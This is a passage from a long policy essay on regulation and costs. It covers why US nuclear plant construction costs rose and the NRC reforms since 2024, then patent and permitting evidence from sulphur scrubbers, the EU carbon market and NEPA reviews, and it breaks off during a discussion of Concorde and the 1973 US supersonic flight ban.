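| 1968–69 | 26 | $361 | $1,062 | 55 | 107 |
| 1970–71 | 12 | $404 | $1,407 | 59 | 132 |
| 1972–73 | 7 | $594 | $1,891 | 65 | 131 |
| 1974–75 | 14 | $615 | $2,346 | 68 | 132 |
| 1976–77 | 5 | $794 | $2,132 | 74 | 112 |

(Costs are averages in 1982 dollars per kilowatt.)

Overnight costs nearly quadrupled in eight years, and utilities kept expecting to pay between a quarter and a half of what they eventually paid. About three-quarters of the increase in total cost came from the extra labour, materials and equipment that later plants needed. Interest and rising prices during construction also added to the total.

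The table understates the later costs because it leaves out plants due to open after 1986, including some of the slowest to build. *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* (Pielke, 2026) gives a range, in 2010 dollars, from roughly $1,000 per kilowatt in the 1960s to nearly $11,000 for plants finished after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The often-cited tenfold rise seems to compare cheap early plants with the most expensive late ones.

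### How the rules changed

The Atomic Energy Commission regulated reactors until 1975, when the NRC took over. Both published regulatory guides, which describe acceptable ways to design and build parts of a plant. The energy analyst Charles Komanoff counted 21 guides in 1971 and 143 in 1978. In his account, quoted in the Institute for Progress' *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), the guides led builders to strengthen structures, restrain pipes in case they burst, put up barriers against fire and flooding, and test components under accident conditions. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade group, estimated that the changes of the 1970s doubled the materials, equipment and labour needed for each unit of capacity and tripled the design work.

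The Forum had an interest in blaming regulators. Oak Ridge, a government laboratory, estimated the increase in materials between the early 1970s and 1980 at only 25 to 50%. Some of the new requirements also filled serious gaps. Designers had not considered earthquakes until a utility proposed a reactor at Bodega Bay in California, near the San Andreas fault.

In 1971, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court ruled that a new law required the commission to assess each reactor's environmental effects. According to Pielke, the ruling affected 88 reactors under construction or in licensing. Ted Nordhaus writes in the Breakthrough Institute essay *It's the Regulation, Stupid* that licensing stopped for two years while the commission rewrote its rules. Reactors finished afterwards took over two years longer to build and cost about 25% more.

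This comparison can't isolate the effect of the ruling. In the table, costs rose by about 18% for each year that construction started later, so we would expect a gap of 25% between any two groups of plants begun a year or two apart.

Three Mile Island had a similar effect on a larger scale. In March 1979 one of the Pennsylvania plant's reactors partly melted, though very little radiation escaped. The NRC paused licensing and then issued hundreds of new requirements, many of which applied to plants already running or half built. *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that reactors under construction at the time of the accident had a median overnight cost 2.8 times that of reactors finished before it and took 2.2 times as long to build.

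Much of that difference would probably have appeared without the accident. Most of the plants finished after it were also started later, when costs were already rising fast, and troubled projects were more likely to be unfinished in 1979. The Institute for Progress cites an estimate that the new safety requirements added 10% to the labour cost and 15% to the material cost of a new plant. Changing a half-built plant costs more than that, but it did not have to triple the total cost. St. Lucie 2 in Florida was under construction during the accident, and its owner built it in six years for $3,100 per kilowatt in 2010 dollars.

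### One change on a half-built plant

Suppose the NRC decides that a backup cooling pipe must run farther from the main one, so that a single fire can't destroy both. If nobody has started building, an engineer moves a line on a drawing. On a half-built plant, the new route may cross an existing concrete beam. Engineers must work out whether they can cut a hole in the beam or need to find another route. Workers then remove the old pipe and install the new one. Electricians who were about to lay cables in the same room have to wait or move to another job. Inspectors check the new drawings and then the new welds.

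Even small changes could take weeks. When workers at the Diablo Canyon plant in California found two parts in each other's way, they had to record the conflict, send it to an engineer and wait for an approved drawing before continuing. On an ordinary building site, they would have fixed the problem themselves. Komanoff's source at the plant said there were thousands of these changes.

Interest can easily become the largest cost of a change. The redesign and rework might cost $3 million, and idle workers another $1 million. If the owner has already spent $2 billion at 10% interest, delaying the opening by a month adds about $17 million in interest. However, a change delays the opening only if other essential work depends on it, and several changes may share the same delay.

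In a 1980 survey, workers at nuclear construction sites reported losing an average of 11 hours a week because they lacked materials or tools, 8 hours because other crews were in the way, and almost 6 hours because they had to redo work. Poor management can cause all three problems, but so can rule changes, because the resulting design changes disrupt deliveries and schedules and force crews to redo finished work.

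### Separating regulation from time

Komanoff's 1981 book *Power Plant Cost Escalation* was one of the first statistical studies of these costs. He argued that as the number of plants grew, regulators demanded more of each one to keep the total risk to the public from growing, so he used the size of the nuclear industry as a stand-in for the strictness of regulation. A 1980 study attributed a 176% increase in plant costs between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s to regulation.

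In the Energy Information Administration's own analysis, neither the size of the industry nor the number of regulations predicted costs better than the date construction began. Because the industry and the number of regulations grew at the same time, a researcher who blames regulation for higher costs may be measuring the effect of some other change over the same years.

The agency used the date construction started as its measure of the rules in force at the time. With other factors held constant, overnight costs rose 9% for each year that construction started later. A project that took 1% longer to build also cost 1.2% more, excluding interest.

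These two results account for most of the rise in cost. Growth of 9% a year doubles the cost over eight years (1.09⁸ ≈ 2.0). Average construction time rose 45%, from 91 to 132 months, which implies a further 56% rise in cost (1.45^1.2 ≈ 1.56). Together they imply a threefold rise, while the actual rise was nearly fourfold.

Neither result measures regulation alone. The yearly 9% includes anything that steadily raised costs, and it could also understate the effect of regulation if builders were learning from experience, which lowered costs. Long construction exposed a project to more rule changes, but unfinished designs, idle workers and low morale also made projects slow and expensive. The agency said it could not separate the effects of managers' mistakes from those of regulators' changes with the data it had.

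It did find strong evidence that management mattered. Utilities that managed construction themselves had overnight costs about 35% lower than those that hired an outside manager, under the same regulator. Komanoff had found the opposite for utilities that both designed and built their own plants, but his sample included only six such plants, while the agency's included 18 utility-managed plants. The utilities that chose to manage construction may also have been the most capable ones.

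### Why indirect cost is not regulatory cost

Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), in *Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, compared the cost of a common Westinghouse reactor in 1976 and 1987 across 61 categories. They found that 72% of the increase came from indirect costs, which include engineering, supervision, testing, temporary buildings and payroll taxes. The other 28% came from direct costs, which are the plant's parts and the labour to install them.

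Pielke cites the 72% as evidence that changing rules drove up costs. They probably contributed, because inspections and paperwork are indirect costs. But indirect costs also rise on any slow or badly run project, which needs supervisors and temporary buildings for longer. Rules can also raise direct costs, for example by requiring thicker walls, so regulation's share of the increase could be higher or lower than 72%. The engineers who compiled the cost data blamed both new safety rules and designs that were unfinished when construction started.

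To estimate the effect of safety rules, Eash-Gates and colleagues studied the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete shell around the reactor. Its direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. They attributed about 30% of the increase to safety staff and quality checks interfering with construction, and about 30% to research and development, mainly a new design with a much thicker steel shell. They attributed the remaining 40% to other declines in on-site performance.

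The 30% applies to a building that made up only 3 to 4% of a plant's cost, but the Institute for Progress reports it as a minimum for whole plants. The Institute also gives the period as 1976 to 1988, which is less than a third of the time the estimate covers. The 30% is a rough estimate, because Eash-Gates and colleagues had to judge why work had slowed down. The true share for this building could be higher, since one aim of the new design was safety.

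The timing of the slowdown points to regulation. Between 1976 and 1987, workers building nuclear plants came to place about half as much concrete per hour and 40% less steel. Their productivity fell five to six times faster than in construction generally, and it dropped sharply between 1979 and 1980, just after the Three Mile Island accident.

Eash-Gates and colleagues also tested whether building the same design repeatedly had made it cheaper. Engineers often assume that cost follows

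*C* = *a* × *x*^(−*b*),

where *x* is the total capacity built so far and *a* is a constant. Each time *x* doubles, the cost falls by a fraction 1 − 2^(−*b*), called the learning rate. Forecasts for nuclear power usually assume a learning rate of 1 to 10%. For 107 American plants the actual rate was −115%, meaning that costs more than doubled with each doubling of capacity. The researchers then looked separately at the four standard designs that utilities had built most. In three of them the first plant was the cheapest, and in the fourth it was among the cheapest.

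This is evidence against the view that American reactors became expensive only because each one was different. But plants with the same reactor design had different owners, sites and surrounding buildings, and later ones faced stricter rules. Repeating a design may have saved less money than these other changes added.

### How contracts spread a delay

Forsyth, Larsen and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Stakeholder Involvement in Nuclear Power Plant Cost Overruns*, modelled who causes extra costs and who receives the money. They compared a well-run 1987 plant with a typical one of the same size and year. The well-run plant had an overnight cost of $1.46 billion and took 72 months, against $2.53 billion and 98 months for the typical one.

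| Party | Share of extra cost it caused | Share of delay it caused |
|---|---|---|
| Designers and managers | 41% | 28% |
| Construction subcontractors | 26% | 19% |
| Regulator | 22% | 13% |
| Equipment suppliers | 11% | 40% |

These shares depend heavily on assumptions, including assumptions about how skilled the engineers were and that the regulator was to blame for all rework caused by incomplete designs. They also apply only to the difference in cost between the two plants. Both plants had to meet the NRC's safety standards, so the model leaves out what those standards added to the cost of the well-run plant. The comparison is more useful as evidence that a typical plant could cost 74% more than a good one under the same regulator.

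The contract determines who pays for a mistake. Under a fixed-price contract, a subcontractor who waits six weeks for a corrected drawing pays for the lost time. In the model, subcontractors lose $61 million in profit to problems that others caused, so they have good reason to sue. Utilities building the Vogtle plant in Georgia had an $800 million dispute with their contractors over late regulatory approvals. Under a cost-plus contract, the owner pays all costs and a percentage for profit, so contractors don't need to sue but have little reason to save money.

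Komanoff wrote that owners often had to use cost-plus contracts because changing rules made it impossible to say in advance how much work a plant would require. These contracts give a contractor less reason to control any of its costs, so unstable rules could also have raised the cost of parts of the plant that the rules did not cover.

### Costs in other countries

Lovering and colleagues concluded that rising costs are not inevitable in nuclear technology. They collected construction costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those ever built, and found that costs rose much more in the United States than elsewhere and fell in South Korea.

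Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) disputed this in *A reply to “Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors”*. They pointed out that costs had risen since the 1970s in almost every country in the data. The only clear exception was South Korea, whose figures came from the national nuclear utility and were not independently audited. They also objected that the French figures left out €10 billion of engineering, labour and start-up costs, and that including the small, expensive experimental reactors of the 1950s and early 1960s made the later trend look better.

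Their main objection was that overnight costs leave out interest, which a utility can't avoid paying. If an owner spreads spending evenly over construction and pays 8% interest, interest adds about 28% to the cost of a plant that takes six years to build and 68% to one that takes twelve. Anyone deciding whether to build a reactor needs the full cost, but the overnight cost is better for finding out why plants took more work to build, because interest rates depend on the wider economy. Lovering and colleagues replied in *Apples and oranges* (2017) that their critics had confused, for example, a rise in actual costs over time with the gap between an estimate and the final bill.

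Both sides are partly right. Construction costs rose in most countries, so American regulation can't be the only cause, but in most of those countries they rose far less than in the United States.

| Country | Earlier plants | Later plants |
|---|---|---|
| United States | About $1,000 (1960s) | $7,730 (Vogtle 3 and 4) |
| Japan | $1,300–2,400 (1970s) | $2,200–5,700 (1980s to 2004) |
| South Korea | $3,500 (1972) | $1,690 (1997), then $1,762–2,061 (2008–13) |
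| China | $5,180 (1987) | About $1,300 (most recent) |

(Pielke's figures for overnight cost per kilowatt. Dates are mostly when construction began. The Chinese figures come from a separate dataset, and the others are in 2010 dollars.)

France built one series of reactors after another for a single state-owned utility. Costs rose only modestly within a series but went up with each new design. *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) estimates that French costs at least doubled between the 1960s and the 2000s. The latest French design, the EPR, has two containment shells and four independent backup cooling systems.

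Liu and colleagues found that construction costs in China had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly stable since. The fall is larger if measured from the first plant in the table, but that plant used expensive imported French technology. The MIT Climate Portal reports that China, South Korea, India and Russia now consistently build reactors for under $3,000 per kilowatt. Vogtle's overnight cost, which excludes interest, was about $10,800 per kilowatt in 2023 dollars, and its total cost with interest was about $15,700 per kilowatt.

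China had 60 reactors in operation and 36 under construction in May 2026, according to the American Nuclear Society's *China’s nuclear power capacity nearly doubled in 10 years* (2026). The Jamestown Foundation's *State-Driven Nuclear Expansion is Winning Energy Race* reports 94 reactors in operation in the United States and none under construction.

### Standard designs, steady orders or lighter rules?

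Nordhaus points out that before South Korea adopted a standard design in 1984, it had imported nine reactors of three different designs, which cost about as much as many of the standard plants it built later. Many people nonetheless credit the standard design for the country's low costs. In the United States, repeating a design didn't reduce costs. Standardisation probably helps only when the same company builds the copies and nobody changes the requirements between them.

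Steady orders are a more convincing explanation, because they keep experienced workers employed and suppliers in business. Liu and colleagues think China saved the most by replacing imported components with its own, some of which cost half as much as the imports. Companies will invest in making these parts only if they expect more orders. Low Chinese wages and errors in converting currencies also account for some of the cost gap with the United States, so the trend within China is better evidence than the comparison between the two countries.

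A lack of steady orders made Vogtle harder to build. When its two new reactors got their licence in 2012, American companies had not started a plant for more than thirty years. In a 2024 report, the Department of Energy blamed the project's problems on inexperienced workers, late deliveries, engineering that was incomplete when construction began, and components that failed tests 40 to 80% of the time. Construction of the second reactor went better and cost less than that of the first.

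Regulation also contributed to the problems at Vogtle. In 2009 the NRC required new reactors to withstand the impact of a large aircraft, seven years after Westinghouse applied for approval of the AP1000, the design used at Vogtle. Westinghouse had to change the building around the reactor. Quality rules also make ordinary materials more expensive. The Institute for Progress cites an estimate that quality control accounts for 23% of the cost of concrete in a nuclear plant and 41% of the cost of structural steel.

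But China's first AP1000, which had a different regulator, took about nine years to build, nearly as long as Vogtle's reactors. This suggests that much of the delay came from building a new and unfinished design.

These datasets do not measure how strict each country's rules are, so it is hard to test whether lighter rules explain the remaining differences. China added safety features after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, yet its costs stayed roughly stable. Liu and colleagues emphasise that Chinese rules are stable, not that they are lenient. Japan's plants took only about four years to build on average and still became more expensive, which suggests that delay does not explain every cost increase.

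The countries with the lowest costs combined stable rules, steady orders, cheap state finance and a few large builders. We can't tell from a handful of countries how much each contributed. The evidence against frequent changes during construction is stronger than the evidence against strict standards, because records from American plants directly document the rework those changes caused.

### Why American utilities stopped ordering

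High costs were only one reason utilities stopped ordering reactors. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor ordered after 1973, and Koomey and colleagues report that 40% of all American cancellations came before Three Mile Island. The accident therefore worsened an existing decline.

Electricity demand grew by about 7% a year until 1973, and then less than half as fast. If a plant took 11 years to build, a utility that expected 7% growth would expect to need about twice as much electricity by the time it opened. With 2.5% growth, the utility would need only about 30% more, and might not need the plant at all. Utilities also cancelled many coal plants, which suggests that slower demand growth was a major cause of the cancellations, although coal plants faced new air-pollution rules in the same years.

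High interest rates fit the timing less well. The Energy Information Administration found that the inflation-adjusted rate on construction loans was negative in five of the years between 1971 and 1981. Real rates became very high only after 1981, which hurt the plants that utilities were still trying to finish. Even when real rates were negative, utilities had to pay the interest in cash, and state regulators often didn't let them charge customers for a plant until it was running. In Washington State, the estimated cost of several reactors rose from $4.1 billion to over $24 billion, and their owner defaulted on more than $2 billion of bonds.

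Safety regulation made utilities more vulnerable to these problems. Construction accounted for about 70% of the cost of nuclear electricity, so tripling the cost of a plant raised the cost of its electricity by 140%. If plants had still taken six or seven years to build and cost what they did in 1970, utilities would probably have cancelled fewer of them. But slower growth in demand would have cut orders sharply even if the rules had never changed.

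### The reforms since 2024

Congress and the president have both told the NRC to license reactors faster. Congress did so in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which also changed the agency's mission. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which set an 18-month limit for deciding on a new reactor and ordered a broad revision of the NRC's rules.

The agency had finished several of the revisions by December 2026:

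- In March it created a third licensing route, called Part 53, which relies more on analysis of risk and covers any type of reactor (NRC (2026)).
- A rule from October lets companies use test results from reactors that the military or the Department of Energy has tried out. They must still show that their own plant meets the NRC's requirements, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Rule to Streamline Licensing* (2026).
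- Hearings on disputed applications will start during the technical review instead of after it. Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026) reports that the agency aims to finish most of them in about a year.
- In November it announced that its independent safety committee would concentrate on new or important safety questions (Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026)).

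The NRC proposed larger changes in July. One would narrow the environmental reviews that followed from Calvert Cliffs and set deadlines and page limits for them, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026). Another would keep the legal limits on radiation but drop the rule that companies must go below them to levels "as low as reasonably achievable" (Nuclear News' *Proposed rules on ALARA, reactor licensing revamp introduced by NRC* (2026)). A third covers most stages of a plant's life. It would revise the quality assurance requirements (Balch & Bingham's *NRC Proposes Key Changes to Reactor Licensing Regulations* (2026)), so it could directly affect the cost of construction.

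According to Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC's reactor licensing revamp* (2026), NRC officials said the longest proposal could save the agency and the industry up to $1.86 billion. That is about 5% of what Vogtle cost, and it would be spread over the whole industry.

Reviews were already getting faster. The NRC gave Kairos Power permits to build small test reactors in 2023 and 2024. The agency finished its safety review of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming in December 2025, after 18 months instead of the scheduled 27.

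Most of these reforms shorten the process before construction, but most of the historical rise in cost came from construction itself. If regulators grant licences quickly and new plants still cost $10,000 per kilowatt, inexperienced builders and a lack of steady orders are probably the main obstacles. If costs fall, the cause will be harder to identify, because the government is offering money as well as lighter rules, and technology companies are now seeking nuclear power for their data centres.

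Comparing the same reactor in two countries could help isolate the effect of regulation. A utility in Ontario began building a small reactor called the BWRX-300 in 2025, and the Tennessee Valley Authority has applied to build the same model in the United States. Wages and equipment will be similar, but the regulators will be different. The Canadian project started first, though, so the American builders may learn from its mistakes, which would complicate the comparison.

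## Other energy rules: evidence from patents and project permits

A reactor's owner needs permission for each plant, but many environmental rules only limit pollution or put a price on it, and companies decide how to comply. Such rules can encourage invention, because a company that finds a cheaper way to cut pollution saves money. Economists have used patents to test this.

### Two versions of the Porter hypothesis

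Michael Porter argued that well-designed environmental rules can pay for themselves. *How Can Environmental Regulation Impact Markets and Trade Patterns*, a briefing from the US International Trade Commission, describes two versions of this idea. The weak version is that stricter rules stimulate innovation, such as research spending, and the strong version is that they also make companies more competitive.

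Suppose a rule costs a power company $10 million a year, and the company's researchers find a way to comply for $6 million. The weak version is true here, but the company is still worse off by $6 million a year plus what it spent on research. For the strong version to hold, the research would have to bring in more than the cost of complying. Patent counts can therefore test only the weak version. Testing the strong version requires data on profits or productivity, and an estimate of what they would have been without the rule.

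The weak version has better support. *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis*, which pooled the results of 58 papers, found that environmental regulation generally increased green innovation and that flexible rules could foster it. *The impact of environmental regulation on innovation* describes a 2008 study by Lanoie and colleagues that tested both versions. The study found that regulation raised research spending but had a negative net effect on business performance.

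### Sulphur scrubbers before and after 1990

Coal-fired power plants emit sulphur dioxide, which a device called a scrubber can remove from the exhaust. A 1977 law required most new American coal plants to remove 90% of it. Utilities could otherwise have switched to cleaner coal, and Congress wanted to protect miners' jobs in states with high-sulphur coal. In 1990 Congress repealed the requirement and created a market in permits. From 1995 the dirtiest plants needed a permit for every ton they emitted, and they could sell unused permits.

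Under the 90% rule, a utility benefited from a cheaper scrubber but not from one that removed 95% of the sulfur dioxide. The permit market rewarded better removal, because each extra ton a utility removed left it with a permit to sell. In *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, Popp (2001) used patents and data on 180 scrubbers to see whether inventors responded to this change.

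Patenting peaked in the late 1970s and did not rise after 1990, but the scrubbers got better. Of the 41 built under the 90% rule, 18 removed exactly 90% of the pollution and only 7 removed at least 95%. Of the 26 that started up under the 1990 law, 19 removed at least 95%. Going from 90% to 95% removal halves the pollution that escapes.

Popp then estimated how the patents affected scrubbers' running costs and sulphur removal. Patents from before 1990 made scrubbers cheaper to run but no better at removing sulphur. Four years after it was granted, an average patent saved about $4,000 a year per scrubber, out of running costs of about $3 million. In the 1990s, each year's patents together also raised the share of sulphur that new scrubbers removed by about 1.6 percentage points.

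The older inventions made almost no difference to how much sulphur scrubbers removed, even when Popp assumed that a patent took 17 years to have its full effect. Under that assumption, inventions from the late 1970s would show up in the scrubbers of the 1990s. Popp was checking whether the inventions could have removed more sulphur but plants had not installed them because they didn't have to.

The estimate has other weaknesses. Utilities did not have to buy scrubbers in the 1990s, so those that did may have been the ones with the most to gain from removing a lot of sulphur. Popp adjusted for the type of coal, but his measure of new knowledge rises from zero in 1990, so it could also reflect anything else that steadily improved scrubbers in that decade. The 1990 law also gave extra permits to plants that installed equipment removing at least 90% of the sulphur, so the market was not the only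 incentive.

Patenting probably stayed low because utilities had found an easier way to comply. In 1995, about 55% of the reduction in emissions came from switching fuels, mainly to low-sulphur coal, which had become cheaper to transport after the government deregulated the railways. Permits sold for around $100 a ton, compared with early forecasts of $250 to $350. A flexible rule can thus lead to fewer inventions because companies do not need them. Measuring progress by counting patents would have missed both the better scrubbers and the cheaper alternative to them.

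The evidence from scrubbers does not support the strong version of Porter's hypothesis. Even with the savings from new patents, utilities spent millions of dollars a year running equipment that many would not otherwise have bought. But Porter's claim was about well-designed rules, so a rule meant to protect high-sulphur coal is hardly a fair test of it.

### The European carbon market

The European Union started a market in carbon permits in 2005, covering more than 12,000 power stations and factories. Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016), in *Environmental policy and directed technological change*, used the fact that the market covered only large sites. A glass factory that could melt more than 20 tonnes a day needed permits, but a slightly smaller one did not, even if its owner was just as big and did just as much research.

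For each regulated company, Calel and Dechezleprêtre looked for unregulated ones in the same country and industry, with similar sales, age and patents before 2005. They found matches for 3,428 of 5,568 companies. They used difference-in-differences to compare how the two groups' patents had changed between 2000–04 and 2005–09. The matched companies also had similar numbers of employees, which they had not used to choose the matches.

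| Group | Extra low-carbon patents, 2005–09 | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Matched regulated companies | 84 | 36% |
| All regulated companies | 183 | 9% |
| All applicants to the European Patent Office | 183 | 0.8% |

The increase shrinks from 36% to 9% partly because Calel and Dechezleprêtre assumed that the unmatched regulated companies filed the same number of extra patents each as the matched ones, estimated at up to two. But the matched companies filed only 14% of regulated companies' low-carbon patents, so the others included some very large patent holders, which might have filed more than two extra patents each. If low-carbon patents had risen by 36% at all regulated companies, the total would be about 580 extra patents, still less than 3% of low-carbon filings in Europe.

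Low-carbon patents doubled their share of all European patents in the years after 2005, but Calel and Dechezleprêtre attribute only about 2% of the increase to the carbon market. Oil prices had also been rising, and they affected regulated and unregulated companies alike. A simple before-and-after study might have credited the carbon market with the increase.

The matched companies' patents on other technologies rose by 1.9%, so low-carbon research apparently did not displace their other research. Calel and Dechezleprêtre also looked at 12,000 likely suppliers and customers of low-carbon technology, in case the inventing had happened outside the regulated companies, but found no clear change.

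This was a test of a weak rule, since permits cost about €10 a tonne on average and were sometimes nearly free. Power companies achieved much of the early reduction in emissions by running gas plants more and coal plants less, which required no invention. A higher price might have had a larger effect.

### How long permission to build takes

The National Environmental Policy Act, the law behind the Calvert Cliffs ruling on reactors, requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before they approve it, fund it or allow it on federal land. It does not limit pollution. The most demanding study is an environmental impact statement. A shorter assessment is enough if the agency expects no significant effect. Agencies can also exclude categories of minor actions from both.

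Resources for the Future, a research institute in Washington, collected data on almost every large solar, onshore wind and geothermal project on federal or tribal land that completed a review from 2009 to 2023. The table combines its figures, from *How Long Does It Take?* and *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court*, with figures for power lines from the Niskanen Center's *From decades to years* and Baranoff and Norris's *A closer look at the role of litigation and opposition* (2024).

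| Project | Average time for a full review | Projects taken to court |
|---|---|---|
| Solar | 27 months | 12 of 32 |
| Onshore wind | 45 months | 8 of 16 |
| Geothermal | About 2 years (only three projects) | 1 of 3 |
| Power lines | 52 months | 9 of 37 |

A few very slow projects raise these averages. In the newest federal data, *NEPA by the Numbers* (Zapatka and Landau, 2026) found a median of 21 months for solar projects and 33 months for all low-carbon energy projects. Most geothermal projects needed only the shorter assessment, which took 14 months on average.

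Geothermal developers also need permission to explore. Pacific Legal Foundation's *NEPA Delays in Geothermal Exploration and the Categorical Exclusion Myth* (2026) reports a median of 105 days and an average of 210 for 133 exploration reviews. The foundation is a legal group that campaigns against regulation, but its figures are a useful check on official descriptions of categorical exclusions, which are supposed to take days or weeks. In its data, 37.5% of them took more than 100 days. The length of a review was almost unrelated to how much land the project would disturb.

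Opponents usually lose in court. They won only two of 18 lawsuits against power lines, both over a single line that the developer had already built. But a lawsuit can harm a project even when it fails. Appeals against solar projects typically took two years or more. Across solar and wind, lawsuits helped to end three projects and seriously delayed six. Even so, Resources for the Future found that projects taken to court took a similar time overall to the others.

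Estimates vary on how often opponents sue. Bennon and Wilson (2023), in *NEPA Litigation Over Large Energy and Transport Infrastructure Projects*, found lawsuits against nearly two-thirds of solar projects, compared with 12 of the 32 in the table. Their data end in 2018, and most of the solar lawsuits followed a rush of approvals in 2010 and 2011, when developers had to start building by a deadline to qualify for federal support.

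### How much reviews hold back construction

Most energy projects avoid a long federal review. Zapatka and Landau found that agencies excluded 91% of energy-related actions from detailed study, though many of these were administrative tasks or research grants rather than power plants. The solar projects in Resources for the Future's data supplied about 10% of new American solar capacity from 2010 to 2023, and the wind projects supplied 3.7% of new wind capacity.

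These small shares could mean that reviews hardly matter, or that developers avoid federal land to escape the reviews. Nobody has a record of the solar farms that developers never proposed, as with the drugs that companies never developed.

Reviews are also only part of the wait. None of the 16 solar projects with complete records was fully operating within five years of its first application. Nine of 24 projects were still unfinished four years after approval. Some developers ran out of money, and others had to wait for a grid connection.

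Power lines are the hardest case to judge. According to Niskanen Center's *Contextualizing electric transmission permitting data from 2010 to 2020*, lines that needed a full review averaged 192 miles, compared with 26 miles for all new lines. Long lines cross more property and jurisdictions, so they would be slow to build under any law. In testimony to the Senate, Pavia (2025) blamed the worst delays on poor leadership and a lack of resources at the agencies, not on the federal environmental law. Environmental Law Institute's *An “Abundance” of Questions* puts more weight on local opposition and on state and local rules about where developers may build. But those rules are also a form of permitting, so this argument defends only the federal law, not permitting in general.

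### Slower building and slower invention

A two-year review of a solar farm delays electricity from panel technology that already exists. Other customers can buy the same panels in the meantime, so the delay does not necessarily slow research.

Permit delays can slow technological progress indirectly, because manufacturers learn by building. Suppose costs fall by 20% each time total capacity doubles. If permit delays reduced the world's solar capacity by 5%, panels would cost less than 2% more. If they halved the number of plants using a new geothermal technology, each plant would cost 25% more. Delays are therefore a bigger threat to young technologies than to established ones, especially if the young technologies depend on federal land.

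Project permits can also keep a developer from switching to a better technology. In 2010 the government approved the Blythe project in California as a plant that would generate electricity from concentrated sunlight. Its developer went bankrupt in 2011. The new owner wanted to use ordinary solar panels, which were becoming the dominant technology, and to build on a smaller area. These changes required a second full review, which the government finished in August 2014.

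### What recent changes have achieved

In June 2023 Congress limited most full reviews to 150 pages and unusually complex ones to 300, and set deadlines of two years for full reviews and one year for assessments. Zapatka and Landau found that the average length of full reviews for energy projects then fell from 317 pages to 269, though 35% were still over 300. The drop is modest, and it does not show that the reviews became faster.

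Official figures do show faster reviews. The Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025) gives a median of 2.2 years for reviews finished in 2024, 28% less than in 2020. The new deadlines can't be the main reason, because at least half of those reviews must have started before the law passed. The figures also leave out unfinished reviews, which may include the slowest.

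In 2025 the Interior Department went further, announcing emergency procedures that allow 14 days for an assessment and about 28 days for a full review. Geothermal projects qualify, but wind and solar projects do not. Researchers could eventually compare the two groups, although the comparison would be poor if the government also made wind and solar permits harder to get.

Since April 2026, geothermal exploration that disturbs up to 10 acres has qualified for a new exclusion, according to Beatty & Wozniak's *BLM Takes Steps to Accelerate Geothermal Exploration on Federal Lands* (2026). The median exploration review took 105 days, so a typical project can save at most about three and a half months, and less if exclusions are slow to process.

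Agencies can also study a whole region or type of project once, then review individual projects more briefly. Zapatka and Landau found that full reviews that built on an earlier study took a median of 593 days, compared with 1,087 days for ordinary ones. The samples were small, and the comparison leaves out the time spent on the earlier study.

### Setting a result or granting permission

The evidence supports distinguishing rules that set a result from rules that require permission for each project. A company can adopt a better method as soon as it works if the rule sets only a result, but it may have to apply again if each project needs permission, as happened at Blythe. Rewarding companies for beating the standard also matters. The 90% rule for scrubbers set a result of a kind, but utilities got nothing for doing better and could not comply just by burning cleaner coal.

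No study here compares the two approaches for the same technology. Popp compared two kinds of pollution rule, and the permit studies measured months of delay, not inventions. The European results show that a flexible rule may produce few inventions if the price is low.

Requiring a specific result works only if the regulator can measure that result quickly and tolerate some failures. An instrument in a chimney can measure sulphur, and microphones on the ground can check whether a supersonic aircraft meets a noise limit. But a regulator can't wait for a reactor accident to find out whether a design was safe, and it can't tell whether a drug works without a trial.

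Where advance permission is necessary, regulators can approve a design once, as they do for aircraft. This works less well for solar farms, because their effects on wildlife and neighbours depend on the site.

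## Aviation: supersonic flight, small aircraft and the steady progress of airliners

The FAA regulates supersonic aircraft, small private aircraft and ordinary airliners, but the three have fared very differently. No supersonic airliner has flown since 2003. American production of small aircraft and business jets fell by about 95% between 1978 and 1994. Airliners have become much safer and more economical, although they face stricter certification than small aircraft.

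### Concorde and the 1973 ban

An aircraft that flies faster than sound creates shock waves, which people on the ground hear as a thunder-like crack called a sonic boom. In 1964 the FAA had military jets make 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City to test whether the public would tolerate them, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026). About a quarter of the residents surveyed said they could not learn to live with the noise.

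In 1973 the FAA prohibited civil aircraft from exceeding Mach 1, the speed of sound, over the United States. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) explains that the agency chose a speed limit because nobody could then control sonic booms reliably or say how strong a boom people would accept. The document now calls the ban "an unnecessary restraint on the growth of the U.S. aviation sector". Some supporters of supersonic flight go further and argue that the ban, not physics or economics, stopped the development of supersonic aircraft.

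The order of events counts against this. Congress stopped paying for Boeing's supersonic airliner, the 2707, in 1971, two years before the ban. The government had been covering most of the cost, and Boeing did not continue without that money. Pan Am and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde, the British and French supersonic airliner, in January 1973, before the ban took effect and nine months before the first oil shock. But the FAA had proposed the ban in 1970, so the airlines may already have been allowing for it.

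Concorde also had serious problems that no American rule caused. The distance a jet can cruise is roughly

range = (*V* / *c*) × (*L* / *D*) × ln(*W*₀ / *W*₁),

where *V* is its speed, *c* is the fuel it burns per hour for each unit of thrust, and *L*/*D* is its lift divided by its drag. *W*₀ and *W*₁ are its weights at the start and end of the cruise, so the last term depends on how much of its weight is fuel. Concorde flew about 2.4 times as fast as a Boeing 747, but its engines burned nearly twice as much fuel per hour for each unit of thrust. Its lift was only about 7 times its drag, compared with about 17 times for the 747. With the same share of its weight as fuel, it could therefore fly only about half as far.

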